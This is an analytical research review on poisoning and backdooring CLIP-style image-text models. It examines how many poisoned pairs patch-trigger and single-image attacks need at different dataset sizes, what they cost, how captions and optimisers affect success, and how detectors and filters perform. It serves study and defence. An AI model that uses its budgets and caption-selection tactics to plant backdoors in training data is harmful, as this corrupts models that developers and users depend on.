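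The replaced images came from expired web domains that anyone could buy. The researchers estimate that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pairs, would have cost $60 in 2022. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked half the time when they poisoned the same fraction of CC3M, about 300 pairs. But this run provides no evidence about whether 300 or 40,000 patched images would backdoor a model trained on 400 million pairs, because both attacks targeted fixed images that the model saw during training and neither used a patch trigger.

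### A thousand pairs as a count and as a rate

The poisoning rate for each image was

$$\frac{1{,}000}{400{,}000{,}000}=0.00025\%$$

The paper's main text gives this figure. The appendix prints 0.000025%, which has one zero too many and would mean 100 pairs per image.

The model trained on 20,000 poisoned pairs, 1,000 for each of twenty images, or 0.005% of the dataset, although the main text reads as if there were only 1,000 in total. Most of the 20,000 were unrelated to any given target, so 1,000 is the right number for a single misclassification attack, but an attacker who poisoned only 1,000 pairs would not be repeating the experiment exactly.

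In CC3M, three pairs were enough to mislabel a chosen image 40% of the time. How that budget translates to LAION-400M, a dataset about 133 times as large, depends on what has to stay the same:

| How the required budget grows with the dataset | Pairs per image in 400 million | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the count stays the same) | 3 | 0.00000075% |
| With the square root of its size | 35 | 0.000009% |
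| In proportion to its size (the rate stays the same) | 400 | 0.0001% |
| With the square of its size | 53,000 | 0.013% |
| *Budget the researchers used* | *1,000* | *0.00025%* |

The researchers used 333 times the original number of poisoned pairs and 2.5 times the original rate. Their result counts against the last rule, under which 1,000 pairs would have been far too few. The weaker result on YFCC15M had left open the possibility that the number required grows faster than the dataset, and it still may, but not very much faster.

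The first three rules all predict that 1,000 pairs should work at least as well as three did in CC3M, so the result doesn't help to choose between them. To show that the required rate falls as datasets grow, the researchers would have had to succeed with clearly fewer than 400 pairs.

The attack was even further from minimal when measured in presentations. Over 32 epochs, the model processed each target image 32,000 times, compared with 90 in the CC3M experiment. An epoch has about 130,000 batches, so each target appeared about once every 130 batches, compared with once every 1,000 in the CC3M experiment. The higher poisoning rate accounts for a factor of 2.5 of this difference, and the larger batches for a factor of three. If the model forgets a poisoned pair between presentations, it had much less time to do so here.

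All these figures treat LAION-400M as exactly 400 million pairs. The poisoning paper lists 408 million, and *Reproducible Scaling Laws* (2023), a study of how CLIP-style models improve with size, gives 414 million, but neither would change the rate noticeably. LAION distributes the dataset as a list of web addresses, so dead links could cause a larger error. lingkai's *open clip*, a model released on the sharing site Hugging Face, used about 269 million of the pairs. If the poisoned copy had been that small, 1,000 pairs would have been 0.00037% of it, and the original rate would have meant 269 pairs instead of 400.

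### Six out of ten

With ten targets, the 95% confidence interval for a 60% success rate is about 31% to 83%. That includes the 40% success rate on CC3M, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack worked better on LAION-400M, even with the larger budget. For the attack on the safety filter, nine successes in ten give an interval of about 60% to 98%. The difference between six and nine successes could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time if the two attacks were equally effective (by Fisher's exact test).

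Even the interval of 31% to 83% is too narrow for predicting the results of another training run. It assumes ten independent trials, but the ten targets shared one random starting point, one order of training examples and one set of learning rates. If those happened to make the poisoning more effective, they did so for all ten images.

The effect on the uncertainty depends on how strongly the outcomes go together. Suppose the correlation between any two targets in the same model is 0.1. Ten targets then contain as much information about other runs as

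$$\frac{10}{1+(10-1)\times 0.1}\approx 5.3$$

independent ones, and the interval widens to about 24% to 88%. The 0.1 is invented, and a single model can't reveal the true value. Estimating it would take at least a few models poisoned in the same way.

The four failures are surprising, because a photo that the model has processed 32,000 times, each time with a caption naming the same thing, should be hard to classify correctly. There may have been too little poison, or the captions may have moved the photo to the wrong part of the model's embedding space. If most captions containing "apple" advertise phones, the photo may end up nearest to ImageNet's class for mobile phones, and adding another thousand captions of the same kind would keep it there.

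The simple averaging formula for caption sets, with the same invented similarity of 0.5, also suggests that caption variety stopped helping long before 1,000 pairs, because thirty captions already bring the photo almost as close to the class description as any number could. Further pairs mainly make the model process the photo more often.

The failures are some evidence against the idea that only the number of poisoned pairs matters. In the RoCLIP experiment, 50 poisoned pairs per target image, in a dataset of 1 million pairs, misled the model on 15 of the 16 targets. The LAION-400M attack used twenty times as many poisoned pairs per image but succeeded less often. If the two attacks were equally effective and the targets were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. Dilution among 400 million pairs is an obvious explanation.

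Dataset size isn't the only possible explanation, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The LAION-400M model's larger encoder should have made it easier to poison, if the pattern in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor tests also holds for single images. But a better classifier might be harder to mislead about an image it recognises well. The researchers don't report their model's accuracy, but an OpenCLIP documentation page hosted by Mintlify gives 63.0% on ImageNet for a clean ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Verma and colleagues' model, trained on 6 million pairs, reached 23.86% before cleaning.

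### Why 1,000 is an upper bound

The LAION-400M run can't establish the minimum number of poisoned pairs because it used only one budget. Finding a minimum takes at least one budget that fails and a larger one that works. For the six images that the model mislabelled, 1,000 pairs were enough, but 400 or 30 might have been too. For the other four, 1,000 pairs were not enough in this model, and the run doesn't show whether any number would have been.

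So an attacker needs at most 1,000 poisoned pairs to mislabel some images in a dataset of this size, but may need more to mislabel any image they choose or to succeed nine times in ten. Because there was only one model, a second run with the same poison might mislabel different images, or fewer than six.

The true minimum may also be lower because an attacker with more control over the captions might need fewer pairs, although the experiment didn't test this. Carlini and Terzis could write any captions they liked, including ones copied from the classifier's own class descriptions, whereas the attacker in the LAION-400M experiment could only use captions that happened to contain the right word.

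The researchers chose a single, generous poisoning budget because they wanted to know whether poisoning would still work on a dataset more than 100 times the size of CC3M, with an attacker who couldn't edit captions. One such budget was enough to test this, and a failed attack at a small budget would have wasted an expensive training run.

But they could have learned much more about the minimum from the same run. Attacks on single images can share a model, so the images didn't all need 1,000 pairs. Ten images at each of six budgets (3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 pairs) would have taken 14,430 poisoned pairs, fewer than the 20,000 they used. They could also have repeated the small budgets on many more images, since 200 images with three pairs each need only 600 pairs. The result would have been a curve with failures as well as successes, instead of a single point, though all the targets would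 still have shared one model.

A patch-trigger backdoor doesn't offer that shortcut, since each budget would need at least one full training run of its own.

### No other run of this size

As of December 2026, searches turned up no other published experiment in which researchers trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on more than 15 million pairs, some of them poisoned. An AI company could have run such a test privately.

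The most likely reason is the computing power required. According to Mintlify's page, training the clean ViT-B/32 took about 4,600 GPU-hours, with 128 GPUs running for a day and a half. At the same efficiency, the 16 GPUs in the poisoning experiment would have needed 12 days. Training 32 such models, the number Carlini and Terzis trained for each backdoor budget, would take about 147,000 GPU-hours, 16 times as many as all their backdoor success tests on CC3M. *CleanCLIP* cites limited storage and computing power as the reason for using CC3M instead of a dataset of 400 million pairs.

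Most later work has stayed at that scale or gone below it. *ToxicTextCLIP* used CC3M and pairs from the Flickr collection behind YFCC15M, and the largest datasets Huang and colleagues used were CC12M and RedCaps, with about 12 million pairs each. Chen and colleagues trained a poisoned CLIP model from scratch on only 50,000 pairs to extend their attack from images alone to images with text. The model gave the attacker's label 93.1% of the time, but its accuracy was 16.2%.

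Other studies avoid training from scratch. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against six backdoor attacks on encoders that OpenAI had already trained. This takes much less compute, but it can't show how much poison would survive among hundreds of millions of clean pairs during the original training.

Defences that filter the data before training are also unproven at this scale. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that found an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 attack set-ups. They measured its running time on datasets of up to about 600,000 examples. When they varied the poisoning rate for one backdoor attack, the filter missed the poisoned examples at all four rates they tested below 5%. The poisoning rate for each target image in the LAION-400M run was 20,000 times lower than 5%.

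## The 2025 reproduction on CC3M, CC12M and RedCaps

Huang and colleagues poisoned many models to test whether a defender could pick poisoned pairs out of a training set. Their work, presented at ICLR in 2025, repeats both of the original attacks on CC3M and extends them to CC12M and RedCaps. In the notes to their code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, they write that they "successfully reproduced" Carlini and Terzis's results except for accuracy on clean images. They attribute the difference in clean accuracy to missing data, since expired links meant they could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs.

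All the models in this table have a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-trigger backdoor | CC3M | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Patch-trigger backdoor | CC12M | about 1,200 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Patch-trigger backdoor | RedCaps | about 1,200 | 0.01% | 96.9% |
| Targeted misclassification | CC3M | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% |
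| Targeted misclassification | CC12M | about 1,200 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Targeted misclassification | RedCaps | about 1,200 | 0.01% | 100% |

The counts are calculated from the rates, assuming for CC12M and RedCaps that the datasets were complete. For the backdoor, each trial is one patched test photo.

These results only loosely reproduce the original ones. The backdoor worked twice as often as the original 50%, with fewer patched images. The single-image attack used a hundred times the original minimum rate, so it doesn't test whether three pairs are enough. A high success rate with 230 pairs is expected, since three pairs succeeded 40% of the time.

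The 100% success rate for single images may also rest on very few trials. If each model had one target image, the three datasets give three successes in three attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 29% to 100%. The backdoor figures can draw on thousands of test photos per model, but they still describe only the models that the researchers trained.

### A coarse grid can't find a minimum

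Huang and colleagues chose their poisoning rates by a coarse grid search, trying a few widely spaced values and keeping one that worked. This is a sensible way to prepare an attack for a detection study, but it can't find the lowest rate that works, because the true threshold may lie anywhere between the value they kept and the next lower one, or below every value tried.

The *CleanCLIP* experiments on CC3M reached a 95% success rate with 75 patched images, about a third of the 230 used here, so the minimum for that dataset is lower.

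The CC12M result is more useful because it lowers the smallest number of poisoned images known to work on a larger dataset. Verma and colleagues had used 3,000 patched images among 6 million pairs. The new backdoor used fewer than half as many images on about twice as much data, and the model gave the attacker's label to every patched photo.

Like Verma and colleagues' experiments, however, this result doesn't show whether the count or the rate matters, because the number of patched images grew along with the dataset. The number needed could even grow faster than the dataset. If it rose with the square of the dataset's size, the 75 images that were enough for 3 million pairs would become 1,200 for 12 million, which is the number they used. Putting CC3M's 230 patched images into CC12M, a rate of about 0.002%, would have been a much better test.

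With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, the patch attack succeeded 99.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1% instead of 0.01%. In CC3M that would be about 2,300 images. This result shows that 0.1% was enough, but not that ViT-B/16 is harder to backdoor. It would be surprising if it were, since larger encoders were easier to backdoor in the original tests. If 0.01% did fail, one reason might be that ViT-B/16 cuts each image into squares 16 pixels wide. A trigger of that size in a random position would usually overlap four squares and be divided differently each time, so the model would have to learn many fragments instead of one checkerboard.

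### Why 50% in 2022 and 100% in 2025?

At the same poisoning rate, on what remains of the same dataset and with the same type of image encoder, the backdoor went from working half the time to working every time. Several things changed at once:

| | Carlini and Terzis | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in CC3M | about 3 million | about 2.3 million |
| Patched images | 300 | about 230 |
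| Attacker's label | apparently a random ImageNet class each time | "banana" |
| Position of the patch | always the upper left corner | recorded separately for each image |
| Models at this budget | 32 | apparently one |

The smaller dataset doesn't seem to explain the result. It had fewer clean pairs to dilute the poison, but it also had proportionally fewer patched images.

Luck could explain the reproduction's results if the original 50% means that the backdoor worked in half of the models. Training one model on each of three datasets would then have a one in eight chance of succeeding all three times, and a grid search raises that chance by discarding settings in which the attack fails. If the 50% means that every model mislabelled about half of the patched photos, luck in the training run explains very little.

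The choice of label could account for the whole gap. "Banana" is a common word in CC3M, so its class description has a well-defined embedding for the poisoned images to move toward, which rarer labels may not have. If the backdoor nearly always worked for the half of the classes that are common in the captions and nearly always failed for the rest, random labels would produce 50% and "banana" would produce 100%, with no other difference between the experiments. Sorting the 32 original outcomes by how often each label occurs in CC3M would test this without training another model.

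The 100% is also an average over test photos that were all pushed towards the same class, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work with a less convenient label.

Captions may also have helped, as they probably did in *CleanCLIP*. Most later studies insert the label into ready-made sentences, a practice that *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard. Carlini and Terzis instead took their backdoor captions from the training data.

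The position of the patch probably matters less at this budget. The training code saves the patch's position for each poisoned image, which suggests that the position varied. In the original tests, a fixed corner worked better below 0.01% and random positions worked better above it, so the two should be about equal at 0.01%. But that crossover comes from z-scores in one training setup, and the *CleanCLIP* results suggest that it can shift.

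The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the network's weights, is a less obvious candidate. Carlini and Terzis report momentum SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.02. The code from 2025 builds partly on OpenCLIP, which by default uses AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. SGD changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the measure of how much the loss depends on that weight. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, which gives rare signals more influence. Take a weight that has had no gradient for a long time and then receives a gradient g from a patched image. With Adam's usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, and a learning rate η, the size of its first step is

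$$\eta\,\frac{(1-0.9)\,|g|}{\sqrt{(1-0.999)\,g^2}}\approx 3.2\,\eta$$

In Adam's update, the size of the gradient g cancels out, so even a small gradient produces a full-sized step. Under SGD, a gradient a hundred times smaller produces a step a hundred times smaller. Real weights also receive frequent gradients from clean images, so Adam's actual advantage would be smaller. Still, Adam amplifies rare signals such as a patch that appears in one image in 10,000.

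However, the optimisers may not have differed. Carlini and Terzis also say that they followed all of CLIP's hyperparameters, and OpenAI trained CLIP with Adam. Their mention of SGD may be a mistake, in which case this explanation is wrong.

No one has tested whether the label, the captions or the optimiser separately explains the difference between 100% and 50% success at 0.01% poisoning, and patch position has been compared only by z-score. A test would start from one of the two setups and change one setting at a time. With eight models per setting and roughly 100 GPU-hours per model, each comparison would take about 800 GPU-hours, far less than the original backdoor experiment. Until someone does this, both figures are valid results, and neither should be quoted as the success rate of the attack.

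### Eight hundred birthday cakes

As a control, Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without planting any poison, since it might flag as many pairs in an ordinary dataset as in an attacked one. Among the highest-scoring pairs, they found a set of near-identical images, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". According to their conference poster, the set contains 798 images, or about 0.03% of the dataset.

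Nobody appears to have put the images there as an attack. But they share a distinctive visual pattern that always comes with the same text, which is what a backdoor requires. They also outnumber the patched images that backdoored the CC3M model by more than three to one. The researchers suspected that models trained on such data had learned the pattern as a trigger. They tried to recover it, which generally means adjusting the pixels of a pattern until the model places images containing it close to the chosen caption.

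The researchers recovered one pattern from their own model and another from a public ResNet-50 that the OpenCLIP project had trained on CC12M. To test the public model, they pasted its pattern onto every photo in ImageNet's validation set and added the cake caption to the classifier as an extra class. The model chose that class for 98.8% of the photos.

The test favours the trigger by describing the extra class with the exact sentence used in the training data. The attack would therefore succeed even if the model had mainly learned to move that one caption's embedding. Carlini and Terzis varied their captions to prevent this. The result doesn't show that the trigger would make a classifier choose "birthday cake" when the class is described in other words.

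A recovered pattern is also weaker evidence than a planted one. Optimisation can often find a pattern that pushes photos towards a chosen text even in a model with no backdoor, because neural networks are sensitive to patterns designed against them. The 98.8% can't rule that out by itself and needs to be compared with results for patterns recovered in the same way for captions that occur only once. The cake case is still more persuasive than a random search for weak points, because the detector picked out the repeated images before anyone looked for a trigger.

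The 798 cake images are from CC3M, but the public model trained on CC12M, so it isn't clear how the cakes reached it. CC12M may well contain the same images, because Google built both datasets from alt-text by similar methods, but we would need the number in CC12M to express this accidental backdoor as a poisoning budget. For CC3M, the case suggests that about 800 consistent pairs can be enough even if nobody designed them, though it can't show that fewer would fail.

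In the control, the detector also gave high scores to ordinary noise, including many pairs with placeholder images. Some websites return a placeholder instead of an error when a link expires, and the downloaded dataset then pairs it with the lost photo's caption. A high score therefore shows that a pair is unusual, but not that somebody attacked the dataset. Because of these placeholders, the "clean" CC3M used in poisoning experiments already contains repeated images with misleading text.

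### Why a rare poisoned image stands out

The detector looks for images whose embeddings have few close neighbours. After training on a patch backdoor, the model places patched images near one another and far from everything else. A large random sample of the training data contains hardly any patched images, so the nearest neighbours of a patched kitchen photo are distant clean images, and it is no longer close to other kitchen photos.

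Huang and colleagues measure this with several scores, one of which is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF). For an image q with k nearest neighbours,

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

where k-dist is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour and NN<sub>k</sub>(q) is the set of q's neighbours. They use 16 neighbours in their examples. Suppose that a clean photo's sixteenth neighbour is 0.5 away and that the same is true of the photos around it. The score is then 1. If a patched photo's sixteenth neighbour is 0.9 away, while those neighbours have a sixteenth neighbour at 0.5, the score is 1.8.

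The detector they recommend, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each of these ratios to the power of the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In five dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 32, so a modest difference in distance can reflect a large difference in density. The ratio of 1.8 then becomes 1.8⁵, or about 19, while the clean photo's score stays at 1.

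This works because the poisoning rate is low. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 1,024 images rarely contains two poisoned ones, so a poisoned image seldom has another near it. At 0.5%, the expected number is about five, still too few to fill a neighbourhood of 16. At about 1.6%, it reaches 16, and a poisoned image may then sit in a dense group of other poisoned images. The researchers' default method therefore assumes that the sample has a low poisoning rate, and they suggest comparing images with a separate reference set when that assumption fails.

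The small number of poisoned pairs that makes these attacks easy to carry out also makes the poison detectable, at least to a defender who has the compute to run the procedure. The poster reports that cleaning a dataset the size of CC3M takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour, but this covers only the scoring. The detector needs an encoder already trained on the suspect images, which takes roughly 100 GPU-hours for CC3M, and the defender then has to train again on the remaining data.

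Huang and colleagues also compared defences that act during training, and found that RoCLIP and SafeCLIP fail to stop single-image poisoning. This conflicts with the two defences' own papers, in which few or none of these attacks succeeded. The new attack repeats one photo about 230 times per epoch on CC3M, more often than RoCLIP's main test did, but a stronger version of RoCLIP had withstood far more repetitions. The number of targets may explain some of the conflict, because the attack's success rate can only be 0% or 100% when a model has a single target image. A single run can therefore show a 100% success rate even against a defence that works seven times in eight.

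### Two detection papers from 2026

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a detector called CASCADE and tested it against nine attacks on CC3M. They poisoned 0.5% of the data, or about 16,500 pairs, which is fifty times the rate in the 2025 reproduction. Without a defence, the patch attack succeeded 100% of the time. The average success rate over all nine attacks was 80.4%, and the weakest attack, based on the mismatched pairs of Yang and colleagues, succeeded 17.8% of the time. CASCADE reduced the patch attack's success rate to zero and the average to 0.12%.

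The researchers seem to have started from a finished CLIP model and trained it further, so these budgets probably describe an easier task than poisoning a model from the start. They trained the models for only ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001, yet the clean one reached 59.7% accuracy on ImageNet. OpenAI's released ResNet-50 model scores close to 60%, while Verma and colleagues' model, trained from scratch on 6 million pairs, reached about 24%.

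The same paper tests DAO and reports that it catches 98.16% of the patched pairs at all four poisoning rates between 0.3% and 0.6%. Identical results are suspicious, since the number of poisoned pairs doubles over that range. Two other figures for DAO contradict each other. Chen and colleagues report that catching every patched pair would mean discarding 2.06% of the clean ones, so every patched pair must score higher than at least 97.94% of the clean pairs. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one, so the AUROC would have to be at least 0.979, but they report 0.9527. The tests support the view that DAO works well against patches, but they don't support figures this precise.

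In September 2026, Li and colleagues found almost the opposite when they tested their TraceGuard filter. They repeated both of the original attacks on 100,000 pairs from CC3M and compared four ways of filtering the data before training:

| Filter | Patched pairs removed | Clean pairs removed | Single-image poison removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' detector | 4.8% | 4.95% | 0% | 0% |
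| Versatile Data Cleanser | 98.4% | 31.01% | 32% | 31.01% |
| Image-caption similarity | 97.4% | 4.55% | 100% | 4.82% |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 4.53% | 100% | 4.81% |

The detector from 2025 did no better than discarding pairs at random in the patch test, and it removed nothing in the single-image test. The likely reason is the encoder. Li and colleagues assume a defender who filters the data before training and has only public encoders. An encoder that has never trained on the poison hasn't learned to treat the checkerboard as important, so it places a patched kitchen among the other kitchens, where it has many neighbours. If so, the result shows that the outlier method depends on training the poisoned model first, but doesn't refute the method.

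Using an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its caption, then dropping the worst matches, was much more effective. This filter caught nearly all of the poison in both attacks because the captions were plainly false. TraceGuard was only slightly better on these two attacks, but its advantage was larger on attacks whose captions fit their images.

Li and colleagues say that they took the poisoning rates from the original papers, but their reported percentages imply much higher rates. At 0.01%, 100,000 pairs would include ten patched images, and a filter could not catch 97.4% of ten images. The smallest number of patched images that fits all the percentages in the patch test is 500, a rate of 0.5%. For the single-image attack, the 32% requires at least 25 poisoned pairs, or 0.025%. That is 250 times the original minimum rate, which would have come to a tenth of a pair.

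If the similarity filter caught the same share of patched images in the full CC3M, only 2.6% of them would get through. An attacker who needed 75 patched images in the training data would have to start with about 2,900.

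## Better-chosen captions, and attacks on models already trained

In the single-image attacks described so far, attackers chose captions only for naming the wrong label. *ToxicTextCLIP*, presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tests whether better captions make the same number of poisoned pairs more effective. The attack changes only the text. It ranks existing captions by how well the rest of the sentence suits the label, so a caption about a refrigerator in a kitchen ranks above one about a refrigerator with a girl leaning on it. A text generator then writes varied captions of the same kind.

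### Thirty-five captions per image

The researchers trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch, some on 1 million pairs from CC3M and others on 1 million from YFCC15M. Training lasted ten epochs, with a batch size of 512. They picked 24 random images, gave each a random ImageNet class as its wrong label, and paired each with 35 captions, so the poisoned pairs for one image made up 0.0035% of the dataset. The paper doesn't specify whether all 24 images were used to poison the same model. If they were, that model trained on 840 poisoned pairs, or 0.084% of the dataset.

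For comparison, they ran the same attack with ordinary captions, using the method of Yang and colleagues. Each trial is one target image:

| Captions | CC3M, 1 million pairs | YFCC15M, 1 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 66.67% (16 of 24) |
| Chosen and generated | 95.83% (23 of 24) | 91.67% (22 of 24) |

The 95.83% is imprecise because a single image changes it by more than four percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to nearly 100%. The improvement over ordinary captions is probably real on CC3M, where chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). On YFCC15M, that probability is about 7%.

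With better captions, the attack seems to have needed much less repetition. In the RoCLIP experiment, also on 1 million pairs from CC3M, 50 ordinary captions per image misled the model on 15 of 16 targets after it had processed each target 1,200 times. Here the success rate was about the same, but the model processed each target only 350 times. The researchers compared the two kinds of caption at only one budget, so we can't tell how many poisoned pairs the better captions save. For that, we would need to know how many ordinary captions it takes to mislead the model on 23 of 24 images.

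The experiments in *ToxicTextCLIP* also come close to comparing varied captions with repeated ones, a comparison Carlini and Terzis didn't report. The attack succeeded on 18 of 24 images when a plain version of the text generator produced rather repetitive captions, and on 23 when the generator favoured variety and a further step dropped near-duplicates. Varied captions should work better if Carlini and Terzis are right, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in ten.

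Success levelled off at about 35 captions per image on both datasets, partly because there was little room left for improvement. Extra captions may also stop helping, as the averaging formula for caption sets suggests. About 35 captions per image are therefore needed for near-certain success in this set-up, but fewer can still work some of the time.

The attack had already succeeded on half of the images by the second of the ten epochs, when the model had processed each target about 70 times, so a developer can't count on avoiding it by stopping training early. With Carlini and Terzis's three poisoned pairs, the model processed the pairs 90 times in total over a full training run, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time. The two results are close enough to suggest that how often the model processes poisoned pairs matters more than how many distinct pairs there are, but the datasets, captions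 and learning rates all differed.

Defences reduced the attack's success rate less than their own papers suggest. With RoCLIP, the attack still succeeded on 17 of 24 images, and on 8 even with ordinary captions. The RoCLIP paper had reported 2 of 16, with more captions per image. The researchers also report a 64.17% success rate against SafeCLIP on CC3M, which can't come from a single test of 24 images, since 15 successes would be 62.5% and 16 would be 66.67%.

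### Is Flickr data harder to poison?

Both datasets had 1 million pairs, and ordinary captions worked on 15 images in one and 16 in the other. These results give no sign that Flickr data by itself protects a single image, so size or chance is a more likely explanation for why Carlini and Terzis's single-image attack did worse on YFCC15M than on CC3M.

The results differ for text triggers. In this attack, adding a rare word to any caption makes the model match that caption to photos of boats. The attack used 100 poisoned pairs, a rate of 0.01%, the same as in the original patch backdoor. It succeeded when an image search for a caption with the trigger returned a boat first. This happened 92.66% of the time on CC3M and 70.62% on YFCC15M. With random captions, the rates were 72.13% and 50.47%, so the choice of captions mattered here too.

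These figures show that a backdoor can be harder to plant in one dataset than in another of the same size. The researchers attribute this to noisier captions in YFCC15M. The figures don't show that a word is easier to plant than a patch, because ranking some photo of a boat first is a different task from choosing one label out of 1,000, and the dataset was a third of the size of the full CC3M.

They also tried their captions with an image patch. A patch attack with ordinary captions put the right kind of photo first 79.27% of the time, and their captions raised this to 85.73%. They don't give the number of patched images, so we can't tell how many poisoned pairs the attack needs.

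### A fixed rate in a growing dataset

The researchers also varied the dataset size while holding the poisoning rate fixed. On both CC3M and YFCC15M, attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs, then levelled off. They present this as support for the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than the poisoning rate.

The test supports only half of that idea. At a fixed poisoning rate, the number of poisoned pairs grows with the dataset. At 0.0035%, for example, there are three or four poisoned pairs in 100,000 and 35 in 1 million. If the rate alone determined success, the curve would have been flat. It rose, so a given rate is more effective in a larger dataset.

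That doesn't mean a fixed count is enough. Suppose the number of poisoned pairs an attack needs grows with the square root of the dataset's size. Going from 100,000 pairs to 1 million would then multiply the number needed by about three, while a fixed poisoning rate would multiply the number of poisoned pairs by ten. Success would rise and level off under this rule too, as it would under any rule in which the number needed grows more slowly than the dataset.

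Even the case against the poisoning rate is weaker than it looks, because an attack on a small dataset can fail when the model hasn't learned to classify well, even if there is enough poison. A larger dataset also means more training steps when the number of epochs is fixed.

A better test would keep 35 poisoned captions per image and add clean pairs. The researchers were already using a subset of YFCC15M, so they could have gone from 1 million pairs to 15 million without changing the data source. If the attack still succeeded on about 22 of 24 images, 35 captions per image would be enough over that range. A lower success rate would show that the clean pairs dilute the poison. The largest run would need about 15 times as much computing as the runs they did.

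### Running out of captions

An attacker who copies captions from existing data may not find enough of them. According to *ToxicTextCLIP*, more than half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have fewer than 30 captions in a collection of 1 million pairs. For many classes, the existing captions are also a poor fit. The paper gives "bucket" and "hare" as examples, where most captions describe a background that has little to do with the object.

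This fits the suggestion that the original backdoor, which took its captions from the training data, failed mainly on rare labels. If CC3M resembles the collection in the newer paper, more than half of the possible labels have fewer than 90 captions in 3 million pairs. An attack on one of those labels with 300 patched images would have to use each caption more than three times on average, and repeated captions are easier for the text encoder to absorb.

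The shortage matters most in small datasets. A class with three captions per million pairs would have about 1,200 captions in a dataset the size of LAION-400M, and the poisoning experiment on that dataset used 1,000 per image. If the number of captions an attack needs grows more slowly than the dataset, copying captions becomes easier as datasets grow.

The shortage of captions doesn't set a minimum for poisoning in general, since attackers can also write their own. *ToxicTextCLIP* uses a generator partly to produce more of them.

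### Starting from OpenAI's finished model

Many recent papers report poisoning budgets from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers fine-tune OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model on a small dataset that contains poisoned pairs.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, fine-tuned the already trained model on 400,000 pairs from CC3M, 2,000 of which (0.5%) carried a trigger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%). *BadCLIP++* uses the same budget, and its main experiments also start from OpenAI's model. All three papers study what happens to a backdoor after it is planted, so these budgets aren't minimums.

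| Experiment | Image encoder | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, random patch | ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 99.2% |
| Singh and colleagues, random patch | ViT-B/32 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 89.9% |
| Singh and colleagues, striped patch | ResNet-50 | 200 | 0.05% | 92% |
| *BadCLIP++*, ordinary patch | ResNet-50 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 97.00% |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues, random patch | ViT-B/32 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 84.48% |
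| Abdelraheem and colleagues, random patch | ViT-L/14 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 99.93% |

The trials are patched test photos, and each success rate describes one model rather than a series of training runs.

The 0.3% is a share of the fine-tuning data only, so although it is thirty times the 0.01% in the original backdoor experiment, it doesn't show that attacks have become less efficient. Counting the 400 million clean pairs that the model had already seen would lower the share to 0.0004%, or 1,500 poisoned pairs out of the total, and make the attack look far more efficient than the original. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much poison a pretraining attack would need. The first leaves out nearly all of the clean data, and the second would be right only if the poison had been mixed in with that data from the start, when in fact it came at the end.

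The choice of label also seems to matter less in this setting. Singh and colleagues tried "refrigerator" and "strawberry" as well as the usual "banana", and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with each. They filled the label into ready-made sentences, so they couldn't run short of captions, and the already trained model could presumably recognize all three objects well. But 2,000 poisoned pairs may have been enough to hide any difference between the labels.

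### What a rate means at another learning rate

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. Fine-tuning usually uses a low learning rate to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Each pass over a poisoned pair then has less effect, so an attacker needs more pairs or more passes to get the same result.

A rough measure of how hard the poison pushes on the model is

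$$\text{push}=\text{poisoning rate}\times\text{number of training steps}\times\text{learning rate}$$

The poisoning rate is the average share of each batch that is poisoned. The number of steps depends on the number of passes, the size of the dataset and the batch size. Three attacks, all on models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, show how much the other two factors matter:

| | Word trigger in *ToxicTextCLIP* | Ordinary patch in *BadCLIP++* | Striped patch in *Perturb and Recover* |
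|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | untrained model | OpenAI's finished model | OpenAI's finished model |
| Poisoned pairs | 100 of 1 million | 1,500 of 500,000 | 200 of 400,000 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Batch size | 512 | 128 | 256 |
| Training steps | 19,500 | 39,100 | 7,800 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Push | 0.000098 | 0.000117 | 0.000039 |

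(*BadCLIP++* gives the length of training as ten "iterations". These must be passes over the data, because ten batches would contain only about four poisoned pairs.)

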